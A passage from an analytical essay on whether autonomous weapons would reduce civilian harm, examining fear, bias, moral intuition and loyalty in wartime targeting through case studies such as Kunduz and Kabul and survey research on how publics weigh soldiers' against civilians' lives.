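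McNeal's 70% applies to a small and unusual group of attacks. Fewer than 1% of the planned operations he studied harmed any civilians, so misidentification led to harm in fewer than seven operations in every thousand. Weapon malfunctions accounted for 22% of the harmful incidents, and deliberate decisions to accept civilian harm for 8%. His figures leave out emergency air support for troops under fire, where fear is most likely to matter. The people who misidentified targets in the planned operations had followed a formal procedure for estimating harm to bystanders.

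The military's 4% is probably too low. It covers only the 200 or so allegations that investigators accepted. They dismissed about 1,100 others, often after looking at little more than a short video. More than half of the accepted cases involved someone who walked into view after the weapon had left the aircraft. Such cases are easy to spot on film but made up only 10% of the acknowledged casualties. The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in the whole campaign, but The New York Times concluded that the true toll was far higher.

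Hathaway and Khan's figures also show that attackers often identified the enemy correctly but did not know that civilians were there too. This was a factor in nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries at the sites the newspaper visited. (The shares add up to more than 100% because one strike can have several causes.) In March 2017 US forces bombed a building in West Mosul to kill two snipers on its roof. The strike set off explosives that they did not know about, and the collapse killed 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors and four more next door. A pilot with no emotions would have known no more about those civilians.

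Some of these gaps in knowledge came from haste or pressure within the bureaucracy. Before a strike on a supposed weapons factory in Tabqa, Syria, planners relied on intelligence from ten and twenty-eight months earlier, which showed that the building had been a bakery. Before a 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, targeting staff spent hours reworking the plan until the casualty estimate was low enough for approval. They predicted no civilian deaths, but as many as 70 people died. Such a forecast can make a disproportionate attack look proportionate, even if everyone who approves it is calm.

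### How much could fear account for?

None of these counts records what the attackers felt, so we have to infer fear's share. In the pellet-cannon experiment with Dutch police, about 35% of the mistaken shootings under threat would not have happened without the threat. If misidentification causes half of all civilian casualties, every misidentification happens under a similar threat, and the same 35% applies, fear would explain about 18% of the casualties (0.50 × 0.35). If only half of the misidentifications happened under threat, fear would explain about 9%. If they all happened under threat, and bullets are so much more frightening than pellets that fear causes two-thirds of the errors, it would explain 33%. The inputs are too uncertain to estimate real deaths this way, but the calculations show that the share of casualties due to misidentification can be several times the share due to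 fear.

Fear probably matters much more in some settings than in others. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, reports that most civilian casualties during the insurgency in Iraq came from shootings at checkpoints and around convoys. These shootings caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. A guard watching a car that doesn't stop has seconds to decide and good reason to be afraid. In Afghanistan, too, misidentification often occurred when troops fired in self-defence at people who seemed hostile.

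Even then, it is hard to separate fear from expectation. CNA describes an observation post in Kunar province whose soldiers had been attacked every day for a week. In May 2011 they saw figures digging on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a weapon across the back, and the commander approved an attack. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles. The attack killed one and wounded four, all aged between 6 and 17. The soldiers may well have been afraid, but a calm observer who had been through the same week would also have expected an attack.

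In Uruzgan province in 2010, by contrast, the crew of a Predator drone watched three vehicles for about three and a half hours from a safe distance. The occupants stopped to pray and drove away from the American troops. Analysts studying the video reported children, but the Predator crew did not pass this on to the troops. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running who wore brightly coloured clothes, as Afghan women often do.

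Lewis also found that drone attacks in Afghanistan in 2010–11 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks by crewed aircraft, according to the blog Duck of Minerva (2014). If personal danger were the main reason for mistakes from the air, drones should have done better. The comparison is rough, because drones may have flown harder missions, their cameras give a narrow view, and the pilots of crewed aircraft may not have been in much danger either. But it suggests that removing pilots from danger is not enough to protect civilians.

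### Vincennes, Kunduz and Kabul

Heller uses three notorious attacks to show how badly people judge in war. He discusses all three under cognitive biases, separately from negative emotions. He attributes each to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favor evidence that fits what one already believes.

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Heller relies on Chien Wen Chia's 2005 study of command teams, which attributes the mistake to the captain's tentative belief that the aircraft was hostile. Before firing, the crew thought more than once that it might be civilian, but the captain stuck to his first idea. The ship's combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, so bad information was not the main problem. Fear probably contributed, because the crew had little time and thought an enemy aircraft was approaching.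 Heller notes that stress and time pressure make confirmation bias more likely. On this account, the captain's guess came from expectation, though fear may have made him hold to it more firmly.

Danger played less of a part in the October 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, at least as Heller explains it. A US gunship fired on the hospital, which was run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 staff and patients. Hathaway and Khan report that the military disciplined 16 service members and called the attack a tragic accident. Heller follows the law professor Peter Margulies, who says the Americans had assumed that the building was a Taliban base and ignored extensive signs that it was not. They took its arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, but arches are common in the region. This is another example of what Heller calls base-rate bias, which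 means ignoring how common a feature is in general. An analyst who was in no danger could make the same error.

In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 Americans. The official investigation cited confirmation bias, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Afghanistan civilian casualties*. Heller says the military expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model as the one the drone struck, in the same location. Observers then read ordinary acts as signs of a plot. Hathaway and Khan list some of these acts, such as loading a package "gingerly", stopping at a Taliban checkpoint, and opening and shutting a gate. The drone's operators were in no danger. Grief and dread after the airport attack may have made everyone readier to believe the worst,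 but the investigators blamed the expectation of another attack, and vague information about the car made it easier to mistake an innocent one for the threat.

People can expect something so strongly that they discount any evidence against it. Before a 2015 strike on two homes in Mosul, observers saw no weapons, but reasoned that Islamic State fighters usually hid theirs. The strike killed four civilians. Near Raqqa, a task force took white bags for explosive material and hit a truck leaving the site. They mistook the flash for a second explosion, which seemed to prove them right. They then won approval to bomb three buildings at the site, which was probably a cotton gin.

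These cases support the advocates' argument less than they seem to. They show that people under pressure misread evidence, which is Heller's main point against idealising human soldiers, but not that anger or hatred caused the deaths. Only the Vincennes case points clearly towards fear. Crimes of passion would be a stronger argument for removing emotion, but the casualty counts above cover air strikes or unintended harm, so they don't measure how many civilians are killed in such crimes.

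### Killing without anger

Armies have also killed huge numbers of civilians under orders and as a matter of routine. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept that rage and hatred cause atrocities, but argue that advocates of autonomous weapons overlook this dispassionate killing. They worry about what they call intensified systematisation, in which classifying people and eliminating them efficiently become the overriding aims. They don't object to military organisation as such.

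To explain how this wears down restraint, they use three processes described by Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied mass violence. Authorisation lets people hand moral responsibility to whoever gave the order. Routinisation breaks the killing into small tasks, so people have fewer chances to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation puts the victims outside ordinary morality. Renic and Schwarz add that the killers lose something too, because they stop acting on their own judgement.

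Renic and Schwarz's historical cases differ greatly in scale and purpose. In the Second Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener hunted guerrillas in organised drives, counted a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured, and cleared civilians off the land. In the Nazi camps, the SS sorted prisoners with coloured triangles and replaced spontaneous brutality with methodical destruction. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara used statistics to manage the war, and the "body count" became a measure of success. Troops came to regard anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy. Renic and Schwarz deny any moral equivalence between autonomous weapons and genocide. They use the extreme cases to show a process that they think also occurs in milder forms.

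Their most recent case is the US drone programme. Officials first justified the strikes as a response to confirmed, high-level terrorists, but standards fell as the killing became routine. Barack Obama later said "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". An intelligence source said analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector".

This history shows that a calm army can still commit atrocities. It is much weaker evidence that calm causes them, because hatred was present in several of the cases. Nazi officials may have processed prisoners coldly, but hatred of Jews had shaped the categories they used. Kelman gave hostility, often racial, a substantial role in mass killing, although he didn't think it was the main trigger. In Vietnam, soldiers were rewarded for body counts, an incentive that could corrupt a furious soldier as easily as an indifferent one.

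Renic and Schwarz also choose cases in which systems went wrong. CNA describes one that went better. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations and positioned snipers in advance to reduce the need for bombs. Civilian casualties from its operations fell, without apparent harm to its missions or its own troops. Lewis says a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. This more systematic way of fighting seems to have saved lives because its purpose was to spare civilians.

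The drone programme comes closest to isolating the effect of dispassion, since its staff faced no enemy fire. But strikes may have become more frequent simply because they cost so little. Renic and Schwarz say in a note that the dehumanisation occurred mainly among policymakers, while many accounts of drone operations stress intimacy and psychological strain. They are suitably cautious, concluding only that autonomous weapons create conditions that "might facilitate" wrongdoing. Routine plausibly facilitates wrongdoing by removing the moments when someone could object. The difficulty for the advocates is that policymakers can still use a machine without hatred, which will never refuse an order, to carry out a hateful policy.

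### Could machines make fewer mistakes?

Advocates can reply that machines might prevent many misidentifications, whatever caused them. Heller points to image recognition and also to accurate aim, which harms fewer bystanders. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, calls for better access to high-resolution video and artificial intelligence. CNA suggests using machine learning to establish normal patterns of civilian life and to better estimate the harm an attack will do.

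Software could also correct for people's neglect of base rates. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 50 similar cars in a city carries a bomb. Its driver will certainly do something that looks suspicious, such as loading a package with care, but so will 20% of the 49 innocent drivers. About ten harmless cars will look suspicious along with the one with the bomb, so a suspicious car has only a 9% chance of carrying it (1 ÷ 10.8). A program that displayed that figure might have made the people watching in Kabul hesitate.

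This argument, however, rests on accuracy, not emotion. Armed forces can also get much of the benefit without handing the decision to attack to a machine. JCOA points out that a sniper's scope can help troops tell a long-handled tool from a weapon. And a machine would not have avoided the errors in Kunduz or Kabul if its makers had built it to treat arches or a particular make of car as a sign of the enemy.

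Machines also make errors. In April 2003 a Patriot air-defence system in Iraq classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator had not checked the available information, which identified the jet as friendly, and switched the launchers to a mode in which they could fire. Seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot.

CNA proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. If autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as a "feasible precaution" under the First Additional Protocol. For a fair comparison, the soldiers would need equally good sensors and as much time to look. Otherwise, a lower error rate could be the result of a better camera rather than better judgement.

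## Should moral intuition and loyalty guide decisions in war?

Better cameras and more time can correct mistakes about facts, but some choices remain hard even when the facts are clear. Suppose a sniper sees a boy of about ten carrying ammunition across a field to enemy soldiers. The law may permit the shot, because the boy is taking a direct part in the fighting. Many snipers would still feel immediately that shooting him was wrong. MacIntosh might call that squeamishness, while other philosophers would say the sniper has noticed something that the law leaves out. Loyalty may push the sniper to shoot, since the enemy could use the ammunition to kill the sniper's friends. If neither intuition nor loyalty deserves any weight, an algorithm is no worse for lacking them.

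### Reasons to distrust intuition

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that people usually make moral judgements by intuition and construct reasons afterwards to defend them. Psychologists had long assumed that people reach these judgements by reasoning. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and neither regrets it. Most people condemn this at once, citing dangers that the story has ruled out. When an interviewer points this out, many still condemn it but cannot say why.

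If Haidt is right, a commander's explanation of why a strike was proportionate may reveal little about how he decided on it. But Haidt's claim is about where judgements come from, not whether they are correct. He also thinks people reason better together than alone, so a legal adviser's objection might change a commander's intuition when private reflection would not. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine replies that private reasoning matters more than Haidt allows. It can interrupt an automatic judgement, and a conclusion once reasoned out can later become automatic. A soldier who has thought in the barracks about child fighters may therefore react differently to them in the field.

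In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2005) went further. He saw no clear reason to give intuitions moral authority if they are the "biological residue of our evolutionary history". His argument uses two imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would pull a switch to divert it towards one person, but would not push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, although both acts sacrifice one life for five. In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases and found more activity in regions associated with emotion when the killing was up close. Singer's explanation is that people evolved a strong aversion only to the kinds of violence that were always possible, such as pushing and hitting, because our ancestors could not kill by pulling a switch.

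Modern war makes the problem worse because so much of the killing happens at a distance. On Singer's account, a soldier would be far more reluctant to bayonet a prisoner than to bomb a house with a family inside. This reluctance therefore protects the family less than the prisoner, even though both need protection equally.

Greene's own position is more moderate. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings (gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible) and a manual mode (conscious reasoning, which is flexible but slow). Good judgement needs both. In a 2014 article with the same title, he argued that people should rely less on gut reactions when facing unfamiliar problems, which neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has prepared them for. He wrote that it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our instincts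 to be good at such problems.

This principle applies to some decisions in war much more than others. People have killed helpless captives for as long as they have fought, and cultures have had centuries to form attitudes to it. Deciding whether twenty minutes of drone footage justifies bombing a house is new. Greene's argument therefore gives little reason to override a soldier's horror at killing a prisoner, but good reason to doubt an analyst's feeling that the men on the screen are guilty.

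### Reasons to trust it

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out a dilemma for anyone who uses brain science to discredit moral intuitions. They can say that an intuition is unreliable because it is emotional or because it evolved, but this inference is weak, since evolution also shaped eyesight and presumably the feeling that five deaths are worse than one. Or they can say that the intuition responds to something morally irrelevant, such as whether the killer touches the victim. This argument is better, but a brain scan cannot show what is morally irrelevant. We have to judge that ourselves, probably by relying on another intuition.

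Berker's point limits what the evidence about soldiers can prove. The case against incidental anger is strong because almost everyone accepts that a friend's death is irrelevant to a stranger's guilt, but that is a moral judgement, not a psychological finding. Loyalty is harder to dismiss because people disagree about whether it is relevant that the man in danger is one's comrade, and no experiment on soldiers will settle that disagreement.

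Some philosophers, including Christine Tappolet, argue that emotions are perceptions of value. On this view, to feel fear is to perceive something as dangerous, and to feel indignation is to perceive something as unjust, much as we see a tomato as red. A perception can be wrong and still be a person's best evidence. The comparison also explains why people can still fear spiders they know are harmless, just as they can still see an optical illusion after measurement has exposed it.

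The philosopher Michael Brady objects that we ask people to justify their emotions but not what they see. If a guard says he fears a man at the gate, it makes sense to ask why, but he needs no reason for seeing that the man's coat is blue. Brady thinks emotions are valuable mainly because they hold our attention and make us look for reasons. For a sniper with the boy in his sights, that would mean treating his unease as a cue to look again and not as a verdict, though combat does not always allow time for this.

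*The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions*, by the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer, notes a more practical defence of intuition by Woodward and Allman, who treat intuitive emotional reactions as useful short-cuts. Someone who has dealt with thousands of people may notice more than they could list.

Researchers can study what happens when such reactions are missing by testing patients with brain damage. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that contributes to guilt, shame and compassion. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it. The patients were more likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several. They condemned harm done for purely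 selfish reasons, as healthy people did.

Greene's supporters can say that these patients reasoned more clearly because emotion interfered less, while defenders of intuition can say that the patients failed to register how terrible it is to smother a child. Berker's point applies again, because the answers alone do not show who is right. A 2010 study by Liane Young and colleagues counts more clearly against the patients. It found that people with similar damage were unusually lenient towards someone who tried to kill and failed. Very few moral theories recommend such leniency, and a soldier who gave so little weight to intentions would have trouble telling a murder from an accident.

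Unlike machines, these patients could still get angry, though they had lost some of their guilt and compassion. In another experiment, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that such patients turned down unfair offers of money more often than healthy people did, even though refusing left them with nothing. Emotion is therefore not a single thing that makes judgement better or worse. The samples were tiny, and no one has tested such patients in combat.

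### Is combat the right place for trained intuition?

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published an article on when to trust expert intuition. Kahneman was sceptical of it, while Klein admired it and had studied it in firefighters. They agreed that the setting must be regular enough for certain cues to predict what happens next, and that the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks mostly do not, however confident they feel.

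Combat meets these conditions for some judgements. A soldier who has patrolled the same road for months may sense an ambush because the market is empty, and he soon finds out whether he was right. But an enemy who learns which signs he relies on can change them.

People who decide who is a civilian usually get no feedback on whether they were right. If a pilot bombs a house in the belief that it holds fighters, he may never learn who was inside. Military investigators may not find out either, since Hathaway and Khan's files show that investigators dismissed most allegations of civilian casualties. A pilot could therefore become more confident over a hundred such missions without becoming more accurate.

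No later event can show whether a judgment about proportionality was right. After a strike that destroys an ammunition dump and kills four bystanders, investigators can count the dead, but they cannot measure whether four was excessive. The best available check is whether experienced people agree, and they do not. In an experiment that the Israel Democracy Institute describes, participants read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The participants included 234 American and Israeli officers, academic experts and 960 members of the American public. The experts disagreed widely, and the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the American officers did. Agreement would not have proved the officers right, but if there is a right answer, disagreement this wide means that many of them are wrong.

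This disagreement undermines the idea that an experienced commander simply sees what is proportionate. It also means that a programmer who wanted to copy a commander's judgement would have to choose which commander to copy.

An intuition against shooting needs less proof than an intuition in favour of it. If the sniper spares the boy, he breaks no law, and an officer can still order another way to stop the ammunition. If he shoots on a mistaken hunch, nobody can undo it. So it is reasonable to let soldiers call off a permitted attack because of a moral intuition, but not to let them carry out a forbidden one on that basis. The risk of this policy falls on the soldiers at whom the enemy will fire the ammunition, and whether they deserve extra weight is a question about loyalty.

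### Judging soldiers by their cause

People favour their own side, and they also favour whichever side they think is in the right. The law of war disregards the second preference, since it gives invading and defending soldiers the same rights and duties in battle. Philosophers call the underlying idea the moral equality of combatants. Michael Walzer defended it in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Jeff McMahan rejects it, arguing that a bank robber does not gain a right to shoot a guard just because the guard has drawn a gun.

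Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, gave 750 American adults one of five invented news stories about two imaginary countries. In every story, soldiers from Eastland attacked a military base in Westria. Eastland had started the war without provocation in some stories and was responding to an invasion in others, but the attack was otherwise the same. According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers who commit war crimes*, 62.8% said the soldiers had acted ethically when fighting in self-defence, compared with 22% when their country was the aggressor. When the war was unjust, 56.9% favoured imprisoning the soldiers simply for taking part, and 40.6% favoured executing them.

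In two of the stories, the Eastlandic soldiers captured the base and then executed 48 unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers. Of the people who read that Eastland was defending itself, 43% wanted no punishment of any kind, compared with 18.5% of those who read that it was the aggressor. Sagan and Valentino call this a moral licence that people grant to anyone they believe is fighting for a just cause.

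The gap between 43% and 18.5% probably exaggerates that licence. Most people wanted to punish soldiers for an unjust war even without a massacre, so some of them were punishing the invasion. The question also asked whether Westria would be justified in seeking prison terms or executions. Someone could think that an invader has no right to try its victims' soldiers and still want an international court to try them. McMahan (2019), in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War*, also points out that the wording covered everyone who attacked the base, most of whom presumably had no part in the massacre. Even so, a figure as high as 43% is hard to explain away entirely.

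McMahan takes the survey as evidence that the public is confused. About one person in eight thought a war of unprovoked aggression was justified. In a follow-up survey, almost three-quarters agreed that ethics "just don't apply" in war, although people in the original survey had readily judged what was ethical in war. Sagan and Valentino fear that writing McMahan's view into law would strengthen dangerous intuitions, but McMahan denies that their data support this.

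Walzer (2019), in *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality*, suspects that people would answer differently if they had first thought about how they would want an enemy to treat their own soldiers. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Sagan agreed that such a prompt would probably have an effect, but said that news of an enemy atrocity would push opinion the other way. He doubted that the golden rule is intuitive, because if it were, "we wouldn't have to repeat it so often to our kids". He thinks many people have an equally natural desire for revenge, which he distinguished from retribution because it can fall on anyone who resembles the wrongdoer.

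Other research gives a better impression of the public. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports on a Cornell dissertation by Stephen Roblin, who ran six survey experiments and found that Americans' support for using force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. He attributes this to innate moral intuition rather than knowledge of the law. Sagan also says that Americans are less willing to pardon convicted war criminals now than they were after US troops massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and he partly credits education for the change. But 41% still supported the pardons President Trump had granted.

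The law of war already requires soldiers to set aside their belief that their cause is just, and people evidently find that hard. A machine that applied the law as it stands would ignore the justice of the cause, so the advocates have a good argument on this point.

### Soldiers' lives and other people's civilians

The law is much less clear about how much danger soldiers must accept to protect civilians. *Inconstant Care* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2023) describes the content of the duty of "constant care" as unclear and contested. The philosophical dispute became public in Israel in 2009, after a war in Gaza. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a general, had published an ethical doctrine for fighting terrorism in 2005. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer criticised them for putting the safety of Israeli soldiers before that of civilians on the enemy's side, and the four debated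 the question in The New York Review of Books.

Kasher and Yadlin rejected that description. They wrote that a state's duties depend on whether it has effective control of a territory. If it does, it is responsible for everyone who lives there, citizens or not, and should act as a police force would. If it does not, its army must make real efforts to spare civilians. In Gaza, they said, these had included leaflets, non-lethal warning fire and more than 150,000 phone calls. Once the army has made these efforts, they argued, the state has no justification for endangering its troops to protect the bystanders who remain, because a conscript is a citizen in uniform and the state owes him a reason for risking his life. Their rule does not mention nationality, but in territory Israel does not control, it has the effect of putting soldiers' lives first.

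Margalit and Walzer asked readers to imagine that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz. Israeli troops retaking it would accept risks to avoid killing the residents. Yet Margalit and Walzer argued that these troops would not control Manara, because an army has no need to attack a place it controls. They concluded that if soldiers must take risks for civilians there, soldiers must do so on any battlefield.

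They also thought warnings were not enough. In Vietnam, American forces warned people to leave "free fire zones", but some stayed because they were old or sick, were caring for someone who was, or had nowhere to go. An army has to find out whether people have left, which usually means putting soldiers in danger.

Margalit and Walzer leave some room for loyalty. A state may risk its soldiers to rescue its own citizens, as Israel did at Entebbe in Uganda in 1976, without having to do the same for foreigners. But they say that when soldiers are the ones putting civilians in danger, the civilians' citizenship is irrelevant. This distinction is plausible. Most people accept that a mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but hardly anyone thinks she may kill the stranger's child to get a kidney for her own.

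A later letter to The New York Review of Books objected that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts and reservists. Unlike professional soldiers, conscripts have not chosen to accept the danger. Dill and colleagues found that the public's views depended partly on whether people thought soldiers had consented to risk their lives, and partly on nationalism. Israelis were more likely than Americans or Britons to put the protection of their own troops first. However, the argument from consent is weaker than it looks, because the civilians in the house have not consented to the danger either.

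Lazar (2013) argues in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* that duties of loyalty can sometimes override a person's right not to be killed. In his view, people have special duties to protect their families, friends and comrades because those relationships are valuable. Armed forces carry out these duties on a community's behalf, and sometimes they can do so only by killing people who have a right not to be killed. One advantage of this theory is that it fits how soldiers describe their motives. It may also explain how a war can be justified even though nearly all wars kill innocent people.

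McMahan's main objection, as Lazar reports it in *A Reply to McMahan*, is that the theory does not explain how a duty to one's associates could override the duty not to kill an innocent person intentionally. The objection has less force against harm that soldiers foresee but do not intend, and most of the argument about air strikes concerns harm of this kind. But loyalty to comrades can also lead soldiers to kill civilians in revenge. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, stopped part of the killing at My Lai by landing between the troops and the villagers. One of his gunners later told Sagan that the troops wanted revenge because the enemy had killed their friends. They could not find the enemy, so they killed people who looked like the enemy.

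The law of war rules out loyalty altogether in deciding which of the wounded to treat first. Under the First Geneva Convention, only medical urgency can determine the order of treatment, so a medic must treat a badly wounded enemy before a lightly wounded friend. States have accepted this strict rule for treating the wounded, but they have never agreed on a similar one for risking soldiers' lives to spare civilians.

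### Putting a number on loyalty

Suppose a commander can destroy a target with an air strike that would kill six civilians, or with a ground raid that would kill one civilian and three of the commander's own soldiers. If each civilian death counts as 1 and each soldier's death as w, the weighted death toll is 6 for the strike and 1 + 3w for the raid, so the raid is better only if w is below 5/3. A commander who thinks a soldier's life is worth one and a half civilian lives should order the raid, and one who thinks it is worth two should order the strike.

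Bohrer and Osiel divide the debate on protecting troops into three camps: Kasher and Yadlin, who put soldiers first; Margalit and Walzer, who put civilians first; and Luban, who values all lives equally. Luban's *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011) examines the risks that Walzer thinks soldiers must take. Equal value gives a soldier's life a weight of 1 relative to a civilian's, which favours the raid. Putting civilians first implies a lower weight, which favours the raid more strongly. Kasher and Yadlin give no number, but their doctrine would favour the strike if the target lay outside Israeli control and the army had done what it could to warn people.

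The American public seems to use much higher weights. In a 2014 survey by Sagan and Valentino, described in OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force*, people chose between shelling an Afghan village, which would kill 200 civilians, and a house-to-house assault, which would kill no civilians but some US soldiers. When the assault would kill 50 soldiers, nearly three-quarters preferred the shelling. If they chose by comparing deaths, they gave a soldier more than 4 times the weight of a civilian (200 ÷ 50). When the assault would kill only five soldiers, about half still preferred the shelling, which implies a weight above 40.

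| Weight of a soldier's life (w) | Cost of the raid (1 + 3w) | Cost of the strike | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (only civilians count) | 1 | 6 | Raid |
| 1 (equal value) | 4 | 6 | Raid |
| 5/3 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 4 (nearly three-quarters of Americans implied more) | 13 | 6 | Strike |
| 40 (about half implied more) | 121 | 6 | Strike |

These weights vary with the scenario, so they are poor evidence of settled convictions. Sagan and Valentino also asked Americans whether they would use a nuclear weapon against Iran to avoid an invasion that would cost 20,000 American soldiers' lives. About 60% approved when the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranians, which implies a weight above 5. The same share approved when it would kill two million, which implies a weight above 100. If people had been applying a fixed weight, approval should have fallen when the death toll rose twentyfold.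 They apparently favoured American soldiers by intuition, without a settled view of how many Iranian lives each one was worth.

An algorithm that chooses between the strike and the raid cannot be vague in this way. Even a rule that seems to avoid numbers implies a value for the weight w. "Never risk a soldier to spare a civilian" makes w infinite, and "always choose the option that kills fewest civilians" makes it zero. If engineers write w into the program as a number, other people can read it and object. If they train the program on commanders' past decisions, it will probably reproduce whatever weight those commanders used, but the number won't appear anywhere in the program. This is one way that the bias of a program's makers can be hidden.

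Making the weight visible does not settle what it should be. A single weight also combines several moral questions that philosophers prefer to separate. In the example, the army kills the civilians, while the enemy kills the soldiers. Someone might think that killing a bystander is three times as bad as failing to stop the enemy from killing a soldier. The harm from the strike would then count as 18 and the harm from the raid as 3 + 3w, so the raid would be better for any w below 5. Two people could disagree about the strike because one is more loyal, or because they differ about how much worse killing is than letting die, and no one could tell which from the final number.

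Errors in the casualty estimate can matter as much as the weight. If planners expect the strike to kill four civilians instead of six, the raid is better only when w is below 1. If they expect ten deaths, it is better whenever w is below 3. If they expect none, as they did before the Hawija strike, they would choose the strike at any weight of zero or more. An army could therefore publish a low weight and still kill many civilians by underestimating how many are there.

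Sending autonomous or remotely controlled robots on the raid would remove the conflict in this example, because the only loss would be one civilian, whatever the value of w.

Even a government that cares only about its own people may have a reason to accept a low weight. Suppose two countries are at war and each faces this choice once. If both order raids, each loses three soldiers and one civilian, for a total of four people. If both order strikes, each loses six civilians. If one strikes while the other raids, the country that strikes loses one person and the other loses nine. Each country therefore loses fewer people by striking, whatever the other does, so without an agreement that both trust, they are likely to end up with six deaths each instead of four.

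This gives some support to Walzer's appeal to reciprocity, and the argument holds even if Sagan is right that few people find the golden rule intuitive. But it requires an enemy able and willing to return the restraint. Kasher and Yadlin were writing about groups that deliberately attack Israeli civilians, and those groups would not obviously fight differently if Israel adopted a low weight. Against such an enemy, the case for accepting the raid must rest on what soldiers owe to the six people in the house.

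## Does the rule of law favour rules carried out by machines?

A squad can sincerely accept a rule that protects enemy civilians and still break it when a friend is in danger. MacIntosh argues that because people can accept a law without obeying it, there is reason to automate the law. He applies this argument to courts, police forces and even the writing of laws as well as to weapons, so it depends as much on what the rule of law is as on what machines can do.

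### MacIntosh's argument

The argument in his 2016 article has five steps:

1. The rule of law exists so that people live by principles applied impartially, for everyone's benefit.
2. The people who apply the law are partial, biased and weak-willed. They get tired, and they cannot work out everything that their principles imply.
3. Legal systems and armies divide up their work, so a machine needs to master only one role, and to do it at least as well as a fallible person.
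4. People can write the machine's rules at leisure and have others check them.
5. Machines that follow those rules can apply the law more impartially than people can, so anyone committed to the rule of law should use them.

Critics say that no machine has the moral understanding of a good human being. In the third step, MacIntosh replies that no single job requires all of that understanding. A detective who gathers evidence need not know how to select a jury, and a private doesn't have a corporal's responsibilities. People in the lower ranks already carry out decisions from above almost mechanically. Police officers, for example, cannot rewrite a law, though they can complain that it isn't working.

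That complaint matters more than MacIntosh acknowledges. Dividing the work is safe partly because people in lower roles can notice mistakes made above them, as when a pilot sees children outside a building the planners thought was empty. A machine that replaced the pilot would have to notice such things too, which makes its one role harder than it first appears.

MacIntosh illustrates the benefit of impartial machines with the example of a civil war. A foreign government wants to arm one side but fears that its allies, after years of religious conflict, would use the weapons for revenge. It could instead use autonomous weapons that it programs itself. MacIntosh thinks these would spare more lives and might bring a more lasting peace, because they would interrupt the cycle of revenge.

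Such weapons might well prevent revenge killings, but they would not be impartial, because the government using them has already taken a side. A good test of impartiality is whether that government would program them to stop its own allies from attacking civilians. The rule of law also normally requires that people can find out which rules apply to them, that they can challenge how officials apply those rules, and that the rule-makers obey them too. Villagers living under a foreign government's weapons would have none of these protections unless the government published the rules and let someone independent hear complaints.

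MacIntosh accepted in his 2014 draft that the argument depends on who owns the weapons. He wrote that he "would take it all back" if he did not expect them to be used mostly within a just system. He was optimistic because he thought that only a fairly just society could build them, and that Russia and China were moving towards the West. In 2023, Heller listed weapons with an autonomous mode on both sides of the war in Ukraine. The two sides cannot both be fighting for a just cause, so the ability to build such weapons is poor evidence that a society is just.

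### WebGeneral

MacIntosh's military example is an imaginary program called WebGeneral, modelled on the medical website WebMD. A platoon leader would answer questions about a proposed mission, such as how risky it was for soldiers and civilians and how important the target was. The program would then apply distinction, necessity and proportionality to decide whether to authorise the mission. MacIntosh thinks a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier, because computers were worse at recognising objects than at applying rules to facts that someone had typed in.

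But the person who types in the facts may be biased. Suppose WebGeneral approves a strike only if the target scores at least twice as high for importance as for risk to civilians. If an officer honestly enters 6 for importance and 4 for risk, the program rejects the strike. If he is angry, or wants to spare his squad a dangerous search, he can enter 7 and 3 for the same target and get approval. The staff who planned the Hawija strike did something similar when they reworked their plan until the casualty estimate was low enough.

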